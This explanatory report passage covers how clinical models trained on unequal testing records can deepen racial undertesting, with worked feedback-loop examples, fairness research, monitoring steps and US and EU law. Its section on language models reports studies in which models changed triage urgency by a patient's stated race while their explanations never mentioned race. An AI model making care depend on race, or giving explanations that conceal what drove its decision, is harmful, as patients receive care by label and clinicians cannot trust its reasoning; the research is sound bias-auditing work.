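The earlier example has two groups of 10,000 patients, with 1,000 sick patients in each. Before the model, clinicians tested 60% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, finding 600 and 450 cases. Suppose the model gives every patient their group's recorded rate as a score, 6.0% or 4.5%. Clinicians then test 60% of patients who score 6.0%, and 16 percentage points fewer for each percentage point a score falls below that, so in the first round they test 36% of group 1. They choose at random among patients with the same score, so testing 36% of a group finds 36% of its cases. After each round, developers retrain the model on that round's records.

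| | Group 0: score | Tested | Cases found | Group 1: score | Tested | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | 60% | 600 | – | 45% | 450 |
| Round 1 | 6.0% | 60% | 600 | 4.5% | 36% | 360 |
| Round 2 | 6.0% | 60% | 600 | 3.6% | 21.6% | 216 |

The third version would give group 1 a score of about 2.2%, although 10% of its patients are still sick. Clinicians applied the same rule to both groups throughout. The disparity came from the first version's labels, and the rule amplified it.

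The loop does not always widen the gap. In this example, the gap in recorded prevalence changes each round as follows:

new gap = true prevalence × k × old gap

Here k is the number of percentage points by which testing falls for each one-point drop in predicted risk. With a prevalence of 10% and k = 16, the gap in predicted risk grows by a factor of 1.6 each round, from 1.5 points to 2.4 and then 3.84. With k = 5 it would halve each round, because clinicians would have replaced their old double standard with a rule under which testing depends only weakly on the score. They would find 525 cases in group 1 in the first round, up from 450. A strict cutoff is the riskiest design, since a tiny difference in score can decide whether a patient is tested.

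Retraining on older records as well as new ones slows the loop. If developers had combined the records from before launch with those from round 1, group 1's next score would have been 4.05% instead of 3.6%.

Researchers have observed some of these links in real hospitals. Two Pennsylvania hospitals recorded fewer bloodstream infections when they restricted blood cultures, and a St. Louis hospital recorded far less cannabis use once it stopped accepting cannabis as a reason for a drug test. The commercial score that predicted health care costs shows that a model trained on unequal care can give Black patients scores that are too low in practice. The evidence that low scores lead to skipped tests, and that retraining then lowers the scores again, comes mainly from simulations. A hospital that never retrains its model avoids that further drop, but low scores could still reduce testing.

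### Fairness over repeated decisions

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, analyze repeated decisions of this kind mathematically. Their main examples are lending and hiring, where outcomes, like test results, are observed only for the people selected.

Equal results among the people selected for testing, such as equal yields, do not guarantee fairness in the whole population. Some measures also become meaningless if an auditor looks only at tested patients. For example, the share of sick patients who had a test is always 100% in that group.

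A hospital can instead fill in the missing diagnoses with predictions. For the difference in disease rates between groups, Valdrighi and colleagues show that:

measured gap = true gap + (u₁e₁ − u₀e₀)

Here uₐ is the share of group a that goes untested, and eₐ is how far the predictions overestimate disease among those patients. Under the untested-as-negative rule, the prediction for every untested patient is zero. In the example above, 10% of untested patients are sick, so eₐ is −10 percentage points in both groups. After round 1, 40% of group 0 and 64% of group 1 are untested. The true gap is zero, so the measured gap is −6.4 + 4.0 = −2.4 points, which is the difference between the recorded rates of 3.6% in group 1 and 6.0% in group 0.

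After round 2, 78.4% of group 1 is untested and the measured gap is −3.84 points. The average error per untested patient has not changed, so the gap grew only because more patients in group 1 went untested. A hospital can therefore reduce the gap by improving the predicted labels or by testing more of that group.

To guarantee a true gap of no more than 4 points, the measured gap and the error in parentheses must each be no more than 2. Nobody can observe that error, so the researchers estimate it from people selected in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now left out. They include everyone selected by at least one earlier version of the decision rule. If three versions each gave a certain kind of patient a 10% chance of a test, such a patient would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being selected by at least one of them. If every version gave that kind of patient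 no chance, the researchers would have no results to weight.

The algorithm therefore encourages some exploration, meaning tests for some patients whom the model would otherwise leave out. In simulations based partly on real data, it was about as fair and effective as an algorithm that could see every true label. The theory assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features and group, but doctors often use other information too.

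### Models that predict or recommend tests

Some developers train models to predict whether clinicians will order a test. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, used 13,115 adult visits from a 2021 national survey of US emergency departments to predict whether clinicians ordered at least one of 20 common laboratory tests or panels. The inputs included age, vital signs, past illnesses, race, insurance and the patient's complaint. The best model had an AUC of 0.83.

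That figure measures how well the model predicts clinicians' behavior. The researchers deliberately left out whether each test was appropriate, and their target does not include the test results. A model that recommended tests for sick patients whom clinicians tend to overlook would therefore have a lower AUC.

By the survey's counts, clinicians ordered tests in 61.8% of visits by White patients, 56.0% of visits by Hispanic patients and 55.4% of visits by Black patients. Age probably explains part of this raw gap, since clinicians ordered tests in 73% of visits by patients aged 65 or over and 49% of visits by those under 40. A model that takes race and insurance as inputs can learn the pattern whatever its cause. Its inputs can also reflect clinicians' concern, because staff measured temperature, pulse and oxygen saturation more consistently in sicker patients.

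Zhang and colleagues hope such models will help reduce unnecessary testing. That use carries the most risk for an undertested group. Suppose clinicians order a test for 60% of White patients and 50% of equally sick Black patients. Software that advised against the test whenever the predicted chance of an order was below 55% would discourage it only for the Black patients.

A safer approach is to predict what the test would find or whether the patient would benefit from it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this when they predicted heart attacks and compared the predictions with doctors' decisions. The labels then exist only for tested patients. Developers have methods for that problem, but no training method can work out what patients needed from a record of what doctors ordered.

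### Language models and a patient's stated race

Hospitals can also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which tests a patient needs. Researchers check these models for bias by changing only the patient's stated race or another background detail and comparing the answers.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently but kept the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging significantly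 more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on race. According to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups than for those of European descent. The review also describes studies that found little or no racial bias, including one by Ito and colleagues in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. A hospital therefore has to test the model it plans to use on the specific decision it will be used for.

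Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, studied teams of models that discuss a case before deciding. They turned 120 real emergency visits from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV into short descriptions, each with five versions that differed only in whether the patient was White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of no stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which answered separately and then revised their answers twice after reading some or all of the others'. A final step combined the answers into one decision. The researchers tested all 20 combinations of five models and four arrangements for sharing answers.

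Before any discussion, replacing "White" with "Black" changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of comparisons, depending on the model. Across the five models, the Black version was more urgent in 462 of 574 changes. After discussion, the final decisions in all 20 combinations were still more urgent on average for Black patients than for White patients, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. The larger figure is equivalent to moving about seven in every 100 patients up one level. Hispanic patients were rated more urgent than White patients in 19 combinations, and Asian patients were in 18.

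The models' explanations gave no hint of this. In an additional run with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations behind decisions that differed by race mentioned race. Wang and colleagues then tried several remedies:

| Change | Effect on the gap between Black and White patients |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to ignore race | Changed by about 0.02 of a level at most, in either direction |
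| Remove race from the text that the final step reads | Changed by about 0.02 of a level at most, in either direction |
| Warn every model about stereotypes | Grew in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Give each model in the team a different racial version | Shrank by 67% to 94% within the team if every model read all the others' answers |
| Remove race from the text that every model reads | Zero, because the versions become identical |

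The last remedy is the simplest, and it reduced accuracy little or not at all. It may not be enough in practice, because a real record can reveal race in other ways. The warnings failed, so a hospital should measure the effect of a fairness instruction instead of assuming it works.

The study tested only open-weight models, and all five are older and smaller than the leading commercial systems of late 2026. The models also recommended laboratory tests and imaging, but triage was the main outcome, and a more urgent triage level does not guarantee more tests.

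The models' bias runs opposite to the one in St. Paul, where nurses rated Black patients as less urgent than similar White patients. Wang and colleagues consider the models' bias harmful because care would depend on a label instead of need, and unnecessary urgency uses up staff time. The two biases also may not cancel out, since they may affect different patients, and equal averages could hide errors in both directions.

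Changing the stated race in a case cannot reveal the harm from past undertesting. Both versions of the case have the same medical history, whereas a real undertested patient has fewer recorded illnesses. A model that ignored race could still rate that patient as healthier than she is. A hospital that uses a language model should therefore also check the model's recommendations against later outcomes.

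### Monitoring a model from before launch

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) advises health system leaders to set up governance before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. A hospital can apply this advice in four steps to a model that could affect testing.

Before launching the model, the hospital needs at least several months of data on the test that produces the model's label. The data should show each group's testing rate and yield (the share of tests that are positive), overall and for similar patients. Without this baseline, nobody can tell later whether the model widened a gap or inherited one. If testing falls in one group and its yield rises sharply, the cause may be a stricter testing threshold or a change in the mix of patients.

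**2. Silent run.** The model scores patients, but clinicians do not see the scores, so the model cannot influence testing. The hospital then checks which cases the model would have missed. Suppose clinicians' tests find 200 cases in each group during the silent run, and the model scored 20 of the cases in group 0 and 50 in group 1 below the cutoff. Testing only patients above the cutoff would have missed 10% of the known cases in group 0 and 25% in group 1. The silent run cannot show how the model scores sick patients whom clinicians missed.

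**3. Some tests should stay independent of the score.** A low score should never block a test that a clinician wants to order. The hospital can also withhold a random share of alerts, or offer the test to a random sample of low-scoring patients if the test is safe and cheap. If 300 such patients in one group are tested and 12 have the disease, the estimated disease rate is 4%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%, so a useful comparison takes at least a few hundred tests per group. The hospital should store every score, the model version and each patient's chance of selection, which developers will need to weight the results when they retrain the model.

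**4. Stopping rule.** Before launch, the hospital should decide what result will lead it to switch the model off and who has the authority to do so. For example, it could stop using the model if the testing gap between similar patients grows by more than two percentage points, or if random tests find much more disease among one group's low-scoring patients than among the other's.

Small changes in the testing gap are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change, a hospital where clinicians test about 60% of patients needs around 19,000 visits from each group before launch and the same number afterward. Detecting a five-point change takes about 3,000 visits per group in each period. Smaller hospitals could combine their data with others that use the same model. They should also review individual missed cases, since waiting for a statistically significant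 result could leave patients at risk for years.

### Standard testing protocols

A hospital may be able to narrow a testing gap without a model. A standard protocol requires clinicians to order a test for everyone who meets written criteria, such as a fever and a fast pulse, which gives them less discretion to apply different standards to patients of different races or ethnicities.

The evidence that this works is mixed. After the St. Louis hospital changed its policy, its racial gap in drug testing nearly disappeared. But the study compared only that one hospital before and after the change, and the gap narrowed because staff did fewer tests. Correcting undertesting means persuading clinicians to order more, which may be harder.

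Elsewhere, written rules did not eliminate gaps in drug testing at childbirth in Pennsylvania or in brain imaging for stroke in Florida. A protocol cannot help much if clinicians must first suspect the disease or can ignore the criteria without giving a reason.

A protocol is more likely to narrow the gap if it is based on measurements that staff take for every patient and if the software orders the test automatically unless a clinician records a reason to cancel it. But a protocol that depends on the triage score will reproduce any bias in triage, and one that depends on a pulse oximeter may work less well for patients with dark skin. The Florida researchers estimated that using the same thresholds for everyone would close about half the gap in missed strokes, so even a protocol that clinicians followed perfectly might leave a large gap.

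For a cheap, low-risk test, a hospital can go further and test everyone, as Cedars-Sinai does with its postpartum depression questionnaires. Either approach also improves the data for a future model. If recorded criteria determine who gets tested, developers can train on tested patients with less concern that testing depended on things doctors noticed but did not write down. It makes sense to try a protocol before a model, or at least to compare the two during the silent run by counting the cases each would find in each group.

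### US nondiscrimination law

None of the main US or European rules explicitly requires anyone to measure whether clinicians tested racial groups equally, but several could apply to a model that learned from unequal testing.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal funds. Regulations issued in 2024 apply the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines as any automated or non-automated tools that a covered organization uses to support clinical decisions. The definition includes triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so it probably covers standard testing protocols too.

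The regulation on these tools, 92.210, has three parts. The first is a general ban on discriminating through their use (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). The other two require reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (CustomsMobile, 2024). Hospitals have had to comply with those two parts since May 2025.

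The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not its labels. Most clinical models use age or sex, so they are covered even if they don't use race. A hospital must then make reasonable efforts against discrimination, but the text does not explicitly require it to check how many patients in each group had the test. A model that uses only an ECG or vital signs could fall outside the duty to identify, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

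In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that dealt with gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) describes the ruling as limited to the definition of sex discrimination.

The second change matters more for testing gaps. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Models that learn from unequal testing usually cause this kind of harm. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

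LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so removing some of those prohibitions may also weaken Section 1557's protection against unintentional racial bias. Under the Section 1557 regulations, however, the specific prohibitions do not limit the general ban. It is therefore uncertain whether 92.210 still covers a model whose bias is unintentional.

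The July rule also removed a provision that let organizations give race special consideration in order to reach underserved groups. A hospital that set a lower testing cutoff only for Black patients might now face greater legal risk. Correcting the labels, choosing a better target or applying one protocol to everyone avoids that risk.

### Transparency, device and European rules

A 2024 federal rule known as HTI-1 requires developers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including whether race is an input and how the developer checked fairness. The rule does not require testing rates by group. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these "model card" requirements. In November 2026, Runquist described US federal requirements as being narrowed and offered sample contract clauses that hospitals can use with vendors. A hospital can use its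 contract to ask what share of each group in the training data had the test and how the developer labeled patients who did not.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some prediction software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or signals such as ECGs. The agency assesses the safety and effectiveness of the software it regulates, and developers may report accuracy by race. Those figures can mislead if the diagnoses used to measure accuracy come only from patients whom clinicians chose to test.

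The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to addressing the problem. It classifies emergency triage systems and many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their developers must examine where the training data came from, what the data are assumed to measure, what is missing and whether biases could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. For systems that continue to learn in use, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into future inputs. These duties were originally due to apply to emergency triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices, so the original dates may no longer apply.

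Labeling untested patients as healthy is an assumption about what the data measure, so a developer covered by these duties should have to examine it. But the Act does not mention testing rates or specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.
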